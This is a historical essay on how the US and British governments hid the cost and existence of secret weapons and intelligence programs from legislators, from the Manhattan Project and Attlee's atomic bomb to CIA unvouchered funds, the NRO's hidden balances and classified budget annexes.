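In 1947, Senator Millard Tydings recalled that Marshall had asked the Appropriations Committee for a billion dollars and requested that nobody ask what it was for. In his account, the committee wondered whether a billion would be enough. Tydings told the story two years after the war and may have embellished it. Patterson's memorandum confirms only that Marshall testified off the record, and by February 1945 the mood in the House was worse than Tydings remembered. Patterson reported "a growing restlessness and impatience" among members over the project's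 size and cost, and over their failure to learn anything official about it.

### Truman, Engel and other near misses

The War Department could hide the project's money but not its workforce, which by Patterson's count numbered 120,000 in February 1945. The project had struggled to recruit these workers. Constituents wrote to their representatives about the project, and members of Congress passed around rumors of great waste and expensive housing. Patterson attributed the rumors partly to the usual talk about any big construction job.

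The Senate's Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program, which Harry Truman chaired, was the first to come close to uncovering the project. It was investigating how the government ran its war programs, and it decided to visit the plutonium plant near Pasco, Washington. The War Department refused. Stimson wrote to the committee, and although it had a Senate mandate to investigate, Truman accepted his assurance and agreed to leave the matter until after the war. About two years later, Stimson had to explain the project to Truman, who was by then president. As far as the wartime record shows, nobody in Congress went on to examine whether the contractors at the plant were wasting money, although that question had nothing to do with how a bomb worked.

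Rayburn told a historian years later that, shortly after the House briefing, he noticed one of the legislators from the meeting talking to a reporter and thought the man looked guilty. Rayburn asked the reporter whether he was a good American who loved his country, then told him not to print what he had just heard. The paper published nothing about it. Rayburn was guessing at what the legislator had said, but if he was right, one of the very few legislators who knew the secret had leaked it almost immediately.

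Albert Engel, the Michigan Republican who had heard about a scheme for "breaking down the atom", was more persistent than Truman. He sat on the House subcommittee on military appropriations and, according to Thomas's memoir, paid his own way to Army installations to look for waste. When he was refused entry to Oak Ridge, he realized that something unusual was going on there. Early in 1944 he insisted on visiting the project immediately, but Patterson persuaded him to wait.

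A year later, John Taber, a Republican on the deficiencies subcommittee, warned Patterson that Engel was very angry about the department's refusal to give him details. Patterson took Groves to Taber's office, where they met Taber, Engel and Richard Wigglesworth, who was also on the subcommittee. He reproached Engel for having dictated a letter about the project to a stenographer, presumably the one on breaking down the atom. He stressed that Bush and other highly qualified people backed the work and very capable companies were carrying it out.

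He also told the three congressmen, who sat on the committee responsible for the money, that he did not know what the project was. If this was true, compartmentalization had kept that knowledge even from the official who supervised one of the project's two main accounts. If it was an evasion, he was comfortable reporting it to Stimson. Either way, the congressmen did not learn from him what the money was for.

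Engel answered that a member of the Appropriations Committee had a duty to find out what public money was buying, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. The threat was serious because the House was due to debate the deficiencies bill that Wednesday, and one question on the floor could have exposed a project kept secret for three years. Taber and Wigglesworth, who were friendly to the department, suggested showing Engel a rough breakdown of the costs of land, housing, roads and industrial facilities.

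Patterson recommended this to Stimson, expecting it to satisfy Engel for a while. Engel could look for waste in roads and houses, the subject he knew best, without learning anything about the product. Patterson also suggested that Stimson talk to the leaders he had already briefed, and to the chairmen of the Appropriations Committees, about letting two senators and two representatives, chosen for their discretion, take a general look at the two main sites.

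Roosevelt personally approved a trip to Oak Ridge for Engel and a handful of colleagues but died before they could go. Truman, who had himself been refused a similar visit, approved it again. Groves claimed that the 1945 visit impressed the group so much that they asked whether the site needed more money. Edmondson advises taking some of Groves's statements "with a grain of salt", and this one flatters him. She found no record of what Engel thought.

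### Seven leaders and the consent of Congress

Officials hid more from some legislators than from others. Most members knew of the program only through rumor, if at all, because its money sat under budget headings that described other work. Appropriators in the closed sessions knew there was a huge secret project, and by February 1945 some knew its running cost, but officials hid its purpose from them. The seven leaders received a restricted briefing, with no staff to help them assess it. Officials never used the mildest form of concealment, in which a whole committee knows the facts and keeps them secret, though this would have meant telling only a few dozen more people, and the project employed 120,000.

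Pry comes close to saying that the leaders' agreement amounted to the agreement of Congress. He calls it a myth that Congress played no role and argues that the project would have been impossible without the seven. Bush made a related argument in 1949. He wrote that legislators can't all be experts but successful politicians know whom to trust, and that Congress put billions into the bomb because its members had confidence in their leaders and the leaders trusted Stimson. These arguments have some merit. Any legislature relies on committees and party leaders for most of what it passes, and the seven came from both parties. Both chambers also voted the money in the ordinary way, knowing that a wartime military budget would contain secrets.

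But legislators normally give that kind of trust in the open. A representative who follows the Speaker on a farm bill can read the bill, hear the other side and change his mind. In 1944 members outside the circle could not decide to withhold their trust, because they did not know the question had come up. Neither chamber had asked these leaders to approve secret programs on its behalf, and under the House arrangement their first task afterward was to discourage questions from the committee responsible for asking them. The timing also weakened their consent. By the time Stimson came to them, Roosevelt had approved the plants and the Army had spent heavily on them, so refusing would have meant abandoning a half-finished weapon in the middle of a war.

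The seven heard enough to give real consent, and they gave it. Congress as a whole funded the project without consenting to it, and the appropriators in between gave way after receiving an assurance. Officials could probably have told Congress more without serious danger. Several members already knew that the project existed and how much it cost, and by 1945 Patterson himself was ready to send legislators to the sites. Rayburn's story about the reporter is the best evidence against this view, but it is not a strong argument because the leak came from within the smallest possible group.

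Project participants said in later interviews that they doubted anyone could hide a program this large without the strong patriotism of a great war. Pry thinks partisanship might now make it impossible even in wartime. Edmondson is less sure. She told Statecraft that few members receive sensitive briefings today, and that senior legislators on the national security committees tend to keep what they hear to themselves.

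## British nuclear weapons kept from Cabinet and Parliament

Stimson had to bring in the leaders of both American parties because Roosevelt could not command Congress. A British prime minister with a majority in the House of Commons rarely needs the opposition, because MPs of the governing party nearly always approve the government's spending requests, known as Estimates. The people best placed to stop an expensive secret program are the senior ministers in the prime minister's own Cabinet, especially those responsible for money. Clement Attlee's Labour government, elected with a majority of 146, decided in 1947 to build a British atomic bomb, and Attlee hid the decision from most of his Cabinet.

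Attlee could do this because a prime minister chooses who attends which meeting. British governments settle much of their business in Cabinet committees, and a committee's decision binds every minister, including those who don't know the committee exists. The historian Peter Hennessy says in his lecture *A Sense of Architectonic* (1995) that Attlee never had fewer than 16 ministers in his Cabinet, relied on a sprawling system of committees, and disliked reopening settled business. Harold Wilson, who served under him, recalled that when a minister tried to comment on the previous meeting's minutes, Attlee asked whether he disagreed with them. The minister said no, and Attlee went on to the next item.

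### Two committees on the bomb

Attlee had himself been shut out of the wartime bomb project while he was deputy prime minister. In March 1944 the minister responsible for Britain's part in it, Sir John Anderson, suggested telling the ministers for the army, navy and air force. The prime minister, Winston Churchill, wrote back, "I do not agree." According to *The Nuclear Certificate*, the opening essay of Hennessy's *Cabinets and the Bomb* (2007), by early 1945 the king's private secretary knew much more about the bomb than anyone in the War Cabinet apart from Churchill and Anderson. Attlee later wrote that he did not know the project was about to succeed when the wartime coalition broke up in June 1945.

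Within weeks of taking office, Attlee set up a small committee of ministers on atomic energy, known as GEN 75. In December 1945 it approved a reactor at Windscale, in northwest England, to make plutonium. In August 1946, Congress passed the McMahon Act, which barred American officials from sharing nuclear information even with allies, so Britain would have to pay for any bomb of its own.

On 25 October 1946, GEN 75 considered a plant to separate uranium 235, which would cost £30–40 million over five years. Hugh Dalton, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (finance minister), and Stafford Cripps, who was responsible for trade, argued that the recovering economy could not afford it. Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, prevailed. Michael Perrin, a scientific adviser at the meeting, recalled 36 years later that Bevin had insisted on a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it", a remark the official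 minutes omit.

On 8 January 1947 Attlee convened a different committee, GEN 163, which met only once. He and five other ministers authorized research and development on atomic weapons in the utmost secrecy. Dalton and Cripps were not among them (*Chronology* in Hennessy's volume). The government's own historians write in *What's the Context?* (History of Government, 2022) that the absence of spending ministers was "no coincidence", since Britain's finances were desperate. The timing supports this explanation, because Dalton and Cripps had objected to the expense less than three months earlier. Both already knew about the atomic plants from GEN 75, so excluding them protected few technical secrets.

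Attlee later gave a different reason, telling the political scientist John Mackintosh that he had not thought some of his ministers fit to be trusted with secrets of this kind. This is somewhat plausible for Dalton, who resigned that November after telling a reporter what was in his budget before he had delivered it. But Attlee could not have known in January that this would happen, and the explanation does not account for Cripps.

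Most Cabinet ministers apparently knew nothing of the decision, according to History Today's *First British Atomic Bomb Test*. William Penney, the physicist who later led the weapon's design, learned of it only in May 1947, when the official in charge of atomic production asked him to take the job (Nuclear Weapon Archive). Attlee had little reason to fear that Parliament would refuse a bomb. In November 1945 Churchill, then leader of the opposition, had told the Commons he took it as already agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs, and nobody challenged him. Attlee was more likely to meet resistance over the cost, and from his own government.

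### What MPs could find out

Parliament first heard of the program on 12 May 1948, sixteen months after the decision. George Jeger, a Labour MP, asked whether Britain was making adequate progress on modern weapons. A. V. Alexander, the Minister of Defence, answered that "all types of modern weapons, including atomic weapons, are being developed". When Jeger asked for more information, Alexander replied that he did not think giving more would be in the public interest, and the exchange ended there (Hansard (1948), the official record of parliamentary debates). In July 1949 another Labour MP, Emrys Hughes, asked what more the government would spend on the bomb. Alexander replied that he had nothing to add and was sending Hughes a copy of the earlier answer (Hansard (1949)).

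After 1948, MPs knew that the bomb program existed but not what it cost. Officials had spread the cost through the Estimates of the Ministry of Supply, which was responsible for atomic production and much military equipment. MPs voted for those Estimates each year but could not pick out the sums for the bomb.

Churchill returned to office in October 1951 and was briefed on the bomb on 21 November. On 12 December he learned how Labour had hidden the cost. Hennessy describes him as amazed that Attlee's government had concealed a £100 million budget so successfully. The surviving papers include Churchill's exchanges about the financing with Sir Edward Bridges, the senior civil servant who had coordinated the 1947 decision (*List of Documents and Illustrations*). Churchill authorized a test on 14 December.

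Britain exploded its first atomic bomb off Australia on 3 October 1952. Later that month an MP asked Churchill in the Commons what it had cost. He said that "as an old Parliamentarian" he had been rather astonished to find that Labour had spent well over £100 million without telling Parliament. In the same answer he said his own government would follow Labour's precedents in recording the expenditure (Hansard (1952)). Five days later Hughes asked what he would do to give Parliament more control, and Churchill replied that he was content with the precedent for now.

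A Conservative MP, Sir Herbert Williams, protested that the Ministry of Supply's Estimates for the current year contained exactly £100 million, and that any member could easily have found it (Hansard). But Williams was citing one year's figure under a Conservative government, which does not answer Churchill's complaint about the money Labour had spent over several years. Conservative ministers also withheld costs. Hughes asked them about the cost of nuclear weapons in 1956 and of a hydrogen bomb in 1957, each time reminding them of Churchill's attack on Labour, and both times they refused to answer on grounds of the public interest (Hansard (1956); Hansard (1957)).

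Unlike Attlee, Churchill consulted his full Cabinet, asking it in 1954 to approve a British hydrogen bomb. Its first meeting on the subject, on 7 July, broke up in disarray, with some ministers complaining that nobody had consulted them. They agreed to the bomb on 26 July, and the government announced it in a defense policy paper in February 1955. The whole Cabinet had kept the secret for more than six months, which weakens the case for restricting the 1947 decision to six people.

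### Chevaline

Britain's next secret nuclear program ran under four prime ministers. During the 1960s the navy adopted Polaris, an American submarine-launched missile that carried a British warhead. The Soviet Union was building defenses around Moscow that might stop it, so in December 1967 a committee of Wilson's ministers ordered studies of a hardened warhead and of devices to help it get through. The work was first code-named Super Antelope.

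In September 1973, when the research money was about to run out, the Conservative prime minister Edward Heath discussed the project with his Foreign Secretary, Defence Secretary and Chancellor. Lord Carrington, the Defence Secretary, later recalled "a terrible row" with the Chancellor, Anthony Barber, over the effect on the rest of the defense budget. The same four approved full development on 30 October. To find a new name for the program, an official named Kevin Tebbit telephoned London Zoo and asked for an animal like a large antelope, saying he couldn't explain why. The zoo suggested a chevaline. Carrington and Tebbit gave these accounts at a 2007 seminar that Catherine Haddon wrote up for the British Academy.

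Heath lost office the following March, and the new Labour government continued the program. In April 1974 Wilson approved a related nuclear test in Nevada after consulting only his Foreign Secretary and Chancellor. The test took place on 24 May, but the Cabinet did not receive his paper explaining it until 12 September. In November he told the full Cabinet that the planned improvements to Polaris were "relatively cheap" and would not produce a new generation of missiles. The second assurance mattered to his party because its manifesto a month earlier had renounced any move toward a new generation of strategic nuclear weapons.

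The *Chronology* gives these figures for Chevaline:

| Date | Figure | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
| June 1974 | £50 million already spent | A working party on defense |
| July 1974 | About £170 million over ten years | The Cabinet's defense committee |
| 1977 | £810 million (£494 million in 1972 prices) | Prime Minister James Callaghan and a small group of ministers |
| January 1980 | £1 billion (£530 million in 1972 prices) | Parliament |

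High inflation in the 1970s exaggerates the growth in the program's estimated cost. Between 1977 and 1980 the estimate rose by nearly £200 million in cash, but by only about 7 percent in constant prices. The larger real increase came before 1977. Even in 1972 prices, the 1977 estimate was more than twice the total spent and planned in 1974. Wilson had told his Cabinet that the program was cheap, based on an estimate that proved badly wrong within three years. Callaghan and his small group decided to continue without asking the ministers who had heard Wilson to reconsider.

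Chevaline also took technical resources away from other defense work. Sir Ronald Mason, then the ministry's chief scientific adviser and chair of the committee that oversaw military equipment, was less troubled by the overspending than by the project's "enormous demand on technical resources", which he did not think was worthwhile. MPs voting on the defense Estimates couldn't weigh Chevaline against other defense work because they didn't know the project existed.

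Neither main party had much reason to expose the program. Labour ministers wanted to avoid a fight with members who opposed nuclear weapons, and leading Conservatives had approved it. Francis Pym, Margaret Thatcher's first Defence Secretary, revealed Chevaline to the Commons on 24 January 1980, more than six years after development began, and gave its cost as £1 billion.

Thatcher also made nuclear decisions without her full Cabinet. Seven weeks before Pym's statement, a committee of her ministers chose the American Trident missile to replace Polaris. John Nott, then Trade Secretary, recalled that she told the full Cabinet in July 1980, at the end of a meeting, because the news was about to leak to the New York Times. Nott asked whether ministers should be briefed on such an important decision. Nobody supported him, and the discussion took about 30 seconds. When the government switched to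 a later version of Trident in 1982, Nott was Defence Secretary and insisted that the whole Cabinet hear the case. Thatcher was very unhappy but gave way. He told the 2007 seminar that the earlier secrecy had been "completely unnecessary", and that even a leak would have strengthened deterrence.

### The Public Accounts Committee asks for the bill

Pym had given Parliament Chevaline's total cost but not the yearly spending. In May 1980 Lord Gardiner, a former Labour minister, asked how much the government had spent on the project each year and under which budget headings. The minister who answered refused to give yearly figures because they could reveal the project's "phasing and scope". He said the money came from Vote 2 of Class I, a section of the Supply Estimates (Hansard (1980)). MPs had been approving Chevaline's funds every year under a general heading.

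The Public Accounts Committee then examined the programme. In 1981 the Ministry of Defence gave the committee a cost estimate of about £1,000 million, which combined money already spent with projected costs at September 1980 prices. The committee used this estimate in its ninth report of the 1981–82 session, and a minister later raised the figure to about £1,030 million (Hansard). Joel Barnett, who chaired the committee, had been the Treasury minister in charge of public spending when Callaghan's group decided to continue the programme in 1977.

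The committee objected that a project this large had run for years without any account to Parliament, and wanted the ministry to report regularly on its major projects. It could not do anything about Chevaline, which entered service in summer 1982. The Commons did not formally take note of the report until March 1984, in a single motion that covered 46 of the committee's reports (Hansard (1984)). But the demand had some effect. The ministry began to list its major projects for the committee, and the government promised to inform it about major defense spending.

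### Zircon

The journalist Duncan Campbell tested that undertaking while making a BBC television series, *Secret Society*. He learned of Zircon, a planned British satellite for intercepting communications, which he estimated would cost £500 million. When he asked the committee's chairman, Robert Sheldon, about it in 1986, Sheldon had never heard of it.

The government pressed the BBC not to show the program, and the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, raised the matter with the BBC's director general (University of Warwick). Facing a possible injunction, Campbell rushed his findings into the *New Statesman* magazine on 23 January 1987 (FAS). Police raided the magazine and the BBC's Scottish offices. In the article, Campbell accused the government of breaking "a solemn promise" to inform Parliament, through the committee, of all major defense spending (*Secret Society and Zircon*,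 Campbell's website).

An MP raised the charge in the Commons on 9 February and said that the Comptroller and Auditor General, Parliament's auditor and the head of the National Audit Office, had a legal right to examine even the most highly classified defense projects. The one exception was the secret Vote, the budget for the intelligence services, worth about £80 million a year (Hansard (1987)). The £500 million Zircon satellite would have used up that entire budget for more than six years, so it probably could not have been paid for from the secret Vote alone.

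The auditor therefore probably had the power to look into Zircon, but nobody had told the committee's chairman about it. Campbell wrote in the *New Statesman* in 1987 that the government was relying on a "get-out" clause, which supposedly let it withhold projects of this kind. If he was right, ministers could decide which projects the promise covered, and they were likely to leave out a satellite the government considered unusually sensitive.

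### The Afghan scheme and the present rules

A more recent secret, though not about a technology program, shows how little the chairman's position had changed. In February 2022 a Ministry of Defence official emailed a spreadsheet to someone outside the government. It seemed to cover about 150 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, but it held details of more than 18,500 applications (AfghanEvac, a campaign group). Part of it appeared on Facebook in August 2023. Ministers feared that the Taliban would use it to find and kill people, and from that September the government had a super-injunction, a court order that barred anyone from reporting the leak or the order itself.

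Under this order the government secretly set up the Afghanistan Response Route, a scheme to bring the people most at risk to Britain. The ministry expected to resettle 7,355 people through it at a cost of about £850 million. The order lapsed in July 2025, and less than two months later the National Audit Office published *Afghanistan Response Route* (2025), a factual report for the Public Accounts Committee.

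The auditors could not confirm the cost. Forces News' *Balancing secrecy and accountability* quotes their finding that the ministry was "not able to determine exactly" what it had spent. Officials had included the scheme's costs in other Afghan resettlement spending without recording them separately, and told the auditors this was to comply with the court order. Groves's officials had also put secret spending under a true but broader heading. The difference in 2025 was that the ministry itself did not know the exact sum.

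The Public Accounts Committee's *Afghanistan Response Route*, published in November 2025, found that the ministry had deliberately chosen not to tell the committee's chair or the Comptroller and Auditor General, even in confidence (Beyond the Vote, 2025, a site that summarizes parliamentary papers). The ministry had told one audit director that a secret matter existed (Wired-GOV), but this gave the auditors too little to work with. The committee asked for progress reports every six months and for assurance that the ministry would now record the costs properly.

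The Treasury had set out the current rules that August in a *Letter from the Treasury Officer of Accounts at HM Treasury* (2025), which the committee published. According to Beyond the Vote's summary, ministers decide what confidential information to share with committees. New spending alone does not require them to notify Parliament outside the normal reporting cycle. They must notify it of serious losses and contingent liabilities (costs the government may have to meet if some event occurs), but may do so confidentially when the public interest requires it. The Comptroller and Auditor General must receive whatever he needs to give an opinion on a department's accounts, even if the public cannot see it.

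The auditor is in a stronger position than the committee's chair because he can insist on information for his audit, while the chair depends on a minister deciding to share a secret. But the Afghan case also shows that the auditor's right helps him only if officials tell him what they are hiding or leave a trace of it in the accounts. Under these rules, a minister could probably hide a weapons project from the chair until it suffered a serious loss or produced a liability that the government had to report.

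### Britain and the United States compared

The two countries differed mostly because of party control. In 1944 American officials needed the seven congressional leaders to get the money voted. In 1947 British ministers needed nobody outside the government, and they seem not to have briefed any opposition leader. The ministers who knew also sat in Parliament, but they had to defend the government's decisions and could not act as its critics.

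Restricting knowledge to small circles also weakened scrutiny inside the British government. Attlee left his Chancellor out of the 1947 meeting, so the Chancellor could not challenge the cost there, as Barber could with Carrington over Chevaline in 1973. A change of government did not end the secrecy either. Churchill exposed Labour's hidden £100 million but kept its method of accounting because he now had his own bomb program to protect.

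Britain scrutinizes secret programs better once the money is spent. By convention the Public Accounts Committee's chair comes from the opposition, and the auditor has wide legal access to secret military projects. The government must answer the committee's reports, as it did on the Afghan scheme in January 2026. Congress's auditor, GAO, has had more trouble with secret programs, particularly in intelligence. But British scrutiny comes late. The committee reported on Chevaline more than eight years after Heath's group approved it, when almost nothing remained to cancel.

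The committee is still asking for better information about nuclear weapons. In its report on the Ministry of Defence's 2024–25 accounts, it complained that the ministry was not giving Parliament "sufficient transparency" about nuclear spending, which came to £10.9 billion that year, or 18 percent of the defense budget. That share is rising toward a quarter, and the committee said the published costs were too vague for anyone to challenge (UK Defence Journal's *MPs press for scrutiny of rising nuclear spending*). It called for a new mechanism to examine nuclear programs. In the United States, the congressional armed services and appropriations committees already receive classified figures on such programs before they vote.

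## Secret lines in the published budget

American committees receive those classified figures because Congress turned the improvised secrecy of 1944 into a permanent system based on statutes. Roosevelt's officials had relied on a private understanding with seven legislators. In the black budget, as the system is usually called, officials hide public money for secret programs under vague or misleading headings or list it only in classified documents. The journalist Tim Weiner traces it to "Expediting Production", the heading that covered the atomic bomb money. Catie Edmondson, summarizing his view for Statecraft, said that one narrow line grew during the Cold War into many lines hiding many activities.

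### Two powers in the CIA Act

The most important of these statutes is the CIA Act of 1949, which gave the agency two unusual powers over money. One lets the CIA take money from any other agency with the approval of the White House budget office, and the U.S. Code allows this "without regard to any provisions of law limiting or prohibiting transfers between appropriations". The CIA can then ignore any limits Congress attached to the original appropriation.

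Suppose Congress votes $900 million for Air Force equipment, and the budget office and a few appropriators understand that $300 million of it is for the CIA. After the president signs the bill, the budget office approves the transfer and the CIA receives the $300 million. The published law still shows $900 million for the Air Force and nothing for the CIA. The 1809 rule requires agencies to spend money only for the purposes Congress approved, and the 1949 act gave Congress's consent to such transfers.

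The other power lets the CIA spend money without the usual proof. An ordinary agency keeps a voucher for each payment, showing who received the money and for what, which auditors can check. Under the U.S. Code, the CIA may spend money on "confidential, extraordinary, or emergency" matters and account for it "solely on the certificate of the Director". Such unvouchered funds are older than the CIA. In 1790 Congress let George Washington spend money on diplomacy without specifying every use, and an internal CIA study of the agency's authority cites other precedents, including some from the Second World War. The study also concedes that "common sense dictates certain restrictions upon the disbursements of public funds".

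The transfer power hides the amount of money from readers of the budget, and the certificate keeps auditors from seeing how it was spent. Congress has since limited both a little. Since 1993 the CIA and the Pentagon have had to notify the appropriations committees before moving money between them for an intelligence activity that they had not already justified to Congress (U.S. Code). Since 2022 the CIA director has had to tell the intelligence committees and the defense appropriators about any "novel and significant expenditure" within 30 days. That rule refers to the subsection that lists the agency's permitted purposes, but the certificate power is in the next subsection, so a CIA lawyer might argue that the rule does not cover a payment made on a certificate alone. Congress probably did not intend so large a gap.

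### A spy plane bought by check

The U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, shows how quickly the government could start a program with these powers. President Dwight Eisenhower approved Lockheed's design in November 1954 and wanted it kept out of the Defense Department's bureaucracy. On 3 December Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge, met Air Force officials at the Pentagon and asked who would pay for the airframes. Nobody answered, so Bissell and Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, turned to the agency's Contingency Reserve Fund, which Dulles could use for covert work if the president and the budget director agreed. Congress had already provided the reserve, so nobody had to ask it for money to build the plane.

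On 21 February 1955 Bissell wrote a check for $1.25 million and mailed it to the home of Kelly Johnson, Lockheed's chief engineer in Burbank, California. The National Security Archive (2013) found the episode in a CIA history it obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The CIA and Lockheed were about to sign a $22.5 million contract for 20 aircraft, but Lockheed needed cash at once to keep working. The CIA could pay this way, according to Unredacted's *The Secret History of the U-2* (2013), because unvouchered funds were "virtually free from any external oversight or accounting".

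Lockheed delivered the U-2s for $18,977,597, including $1.9 million in profit, or less than $1 million each (India TV, reporting the same history). This was well under the contract price, and the U-2 is probably the CIA's best example in favor of secret funding. But Lockheed's bill left out the engines, which the Air Force diverted from its large orders for bombers and other aircraft because a separate contract might have drawn attention to the project. The full cost was therefore higher, and part of it was recorded in accounts for other planes.

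Dulles waited until February 1956, a year after the check, to tell anyone in Congress about the U-2, and then told only four members. One was John Taber, the congressman Robert Patterson had taken Groves to see about the bomb in 1945. Most other members learned of the program in May 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down one of the planes.

### Code names, vague headings and the Air Force

A contingency reserve could pay to start a $20 million airplane project, but it could not sustain programs costing billions. Most of the money for those larger programs has gone through the Pentagon's budget. The department publishes long lists of what it wants to buy and develop, and some entries have only a code name or a heading such as "Selected Activities" or "Classified Programs". Others have appeared without a dollar amount. Analysts have estimated the missing amounts by subtracting the published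 figures from the account's total.

A budget line with a code name can reveal that an expensive secret program is about to start, even if outsiders can't tell what it is. In 1985 a Pentagon list showed about $80 million for Aurora in one year and about $2.3 billion in the next. Reporters and aviation enthusiasts spent years looking for a secret spy plane of that name. Ben Rich, who had run Lockheed's secret aircraft division, later wrote that an official had picked the name arbitrarily to cover money for the competition to build the B-2 stealth bomber.

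Officials can avoid this problem by putting secret money inside an account so big that nobody notices it. They have long used the Air Force budget this way, and Weiner wrote that much of it was a shell for secret activities. The Air Force now openly separates the money it controls from the money it passes on, which it calls "non-blue". Its fiscal 2024 request included about $44 billion of non-blue money, roughly a sixth of the total. The recipients are classified, though most of the money is generally understood to go to intelligence agencies. The disguise also misleads legislators who have no interest in spying. A senator who compares the Army's budget with the Air Force's will think the Air Force has tens of billions of dollars more for aircraft and crews than it does.

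### The classified annex

Congress can also hide a figure more honestly, by voting for it by reference. The intelligence authorization bill for fiscal 1996 listed fourteen agencies and departments, including the CIA and the Drug Enforcement Administration, without giving an amount for any. The next section defined the amounts as those "specified in the classified Schedule of Authorizations". Members who voted for the bill gave legal effect to a table that most had not read.

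Appropriators use the classified annex in a similar way. Their statement on the 2026 defense bill, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, includes the annexes among the documents that define a "program, project, and activity", the smallest unit of spending that the bill recognizes. A line in the annex can therefore restrict officials much as a public line does, without anyone having to invent a false purpose for it.

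This is an improvement on 1944, when appropriators knew the cost but were refused an explanation of its purpose. But the annex's usefulness depends on what agencies put in it. In the 1990s, the committees that read it discovered that they had missed a large building and several billion dollars.

### The reconnaissance office's building and its savings

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) buys and operates American spy satellites. Its existence was secret until 1992. In August 1994 the Senate Intelligence Committee held an open hearing on how the office had obtained money and approval for a million-square-foot headquarters in northern Virginia that cost about $300 million. Senators said they had never knowingly approved such a project.

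The NRO had spread the cost of its headquarters across existing budget lines, without forging anything, and never presented it as a separate new project. A joint review by the CIA and the Pentagon found no intent to mislead Congress but concluded that the office had failed to follow the rules for intelligence budgets. The senators had clearances, staff and the secret figures, but no budget line was labeled "headquarters".

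Their questions about the building led to the discovery that the NRO had built up more than $1 billion in unspent money without telling Congress or its own superiors at the Pentagon and the CIA, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Agency Reportedly Salted Away $1-Billion Fund* (1995). The office's new financial manager later put the total at about $4 billion. The newspaper reported that the NRO had done nothing illegal. Satellites take years to build, and Congress lets agencies keep money for such purchases beyond a single year. The NRO had kept asking for new money while large sums from earlier years sat unused, and committees that concentrated on each year's request could miss the balance.

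Once Congress knew about the money, it could cut the NRO's budget. House and Senate negotiators cut the office's 1996 budget further than they had planned (Aviation Week's *House-Senate appropriators make additional cuts to NRO budget*). In January 1996 the Pentagon took $820 million of the office's money to pay for operations in Bosnia, which led the Senate committee to ask how much more there was (Aviation Week's *Senate panel sees NRO forward funding larger than expected*). The following month the CIA director and the defense secretary removed the NRO's director, Jeffrey Harris, and his deputy, Jimmy Hill (Los Angeles Times, 1996). President Clinton then sent the intelligence committees a report on tighter financial management and smaller balances at the office (Clinton, 1996, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*).

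Nobody accused the NRO's managers of stealing, and the money could still be spent on satellites or, as it turned out, on Bosnia. But the episode is worrying because an agency with $4 billion could have started a substantial program without asking for a new appropriation. The rules on moving money between purposes would have applied, but the overseers who were supposed to enforce them did not know about the money.

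### Total Information Awareness

The NRO's overseers lost track of money they had approved. Congress publicly ended funding for Total Information Awareness but continued part of the work in secret. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the program in 2002 under John Poindexter, a former national security adviser. It aimed to develop software to search huge collections of records, such as travel bookings and financial transactions, for signs that terrorists were planning an attack.

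The program was unclassified, and the public budget for fiscal 2004 included a request for about $20 million for the main system and considerably more for related research. Because the program was public, newspaper columnists and civil liberties groups were able to attack it as mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2003 Congress restricted its use and demanded a report. The Pentagon renamed it Terrorism Information Awareness in May, but the opposition continued.

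That September, in the 2004 defense appropriations act, Congress barred the use of any funds for the program. The same section exempted "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", which were described in the act's classified annex and paid for from the national intelligence budget. The public text gave no amount, but it limited the tools to military operations abroad and to foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens.

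In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two important parts of the work had moved to a research office at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. The prototype system, which a contractor had been building under a $19 million contract, was renamed Basketball. Genoa II, a set of tools to help analysts anticipate attacks, was renamed Topsail. The people who had worked on them for DARPA could continue their work for the NSA.

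The exception was in the bill for anyone to read, so Congress did not strictly deceive its members. Some members of the committees that wrote the bill must have known what the annex covered. But a voter who read that Congress had killed the program would have been misled. The case for the exception is that tools for foreign intelligence raise fewer privacy problems than a system that searches Americans' records, but outsiders could not check whether the tools were used only for foreign intelligence. Because the work consisted mostly of software and research contracts, it could change offices and names without leaving physical evidence, such as an empty factory, for a reporter to find.

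### Why Richardson could not see the accounts

William Richardson, the taxpayer who asked for the CIA's accounts in 1967, challenged the certificate power in the 1949 act. He argued that Congress could not excuse an agency from the constitutional duty to publish an account of public money.

The obstacle to his suit was an old rule that federal taxpayers generally cannot challenge government spending in court, because each one's share of the cost is tiny and everybody else has the same complaint. In *Flast v. Cohen* (1968), the Supreme Court had made an exception for taxpayers who challenged Congress's use of its power to tax and spend and claimed that the spending broke a specific constitutional limit on that power. A federal appeals court decided that Richardson qualified.

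The Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four. Chief Justice Burger reasoned that the exception did not cover Richardson because he was challenging a law about how the CIA kept its accounts, not a tax or a particular expenditure. Richardson wanted to see the figures and did not claim that the agency was spending money on something the Constitution forbade.

Justice Potter Stewart dissented on simpler grounds. Richardson claimed that the government owed him a duty to publish its accounts. Someone who is owed a duty can normally ask a court to enforce it, and Stewart thought it made no difference that the government owed the same duty to everyone else. He would have let the case proceed, without deciding whether Richardson should win. Stewart's view seems better for a clause about publication, because a failure to publish almost always injures everyone equally, though Burger's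 reasoning does protect the courts from suits by anyone with a grievance about government.

Later plaintiffs also lost. Morton Halperin, a former official who had appeared at a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing on whether to disclose intelligence spending, sued to learn what the CIA had paid private lawyers. In 1980 an appeals court held that the Constitution left it to Congress and the executive to decide whether to disclose such spending.

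### The totals since 2007

Congress was slow to decide whether to publish the total intelligence budget. It twice passed statements in favor, but both chambers voted against doing so on several occasions, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Clinton administration released totals of $26.6 billion for fiscal 1997, while facing a lawsuit from Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, and $26.7 billion for 1998. It then stopped releasing them, and a further lawsuit failed.

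The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 recommended publishing total intelligence spending and the amount for each agency. In 2007 Congress adopted the recommendation to publish a total, but not the agency amounts. The director of national intelligence must now disclose the sum appropriated for the National Intelligence Program, which covers the CIA, the NSA and other agencies that serve national policymakers, within 30 days of the end of the fiscal year. Since February 2011 the director has also published the sum requested (ODNI's *IC Budget*). A separate Military Intelligence Program supports military operations. No statute requires the Pentagon to disclose that program's total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, but it has disclosed figures going back to 2007.

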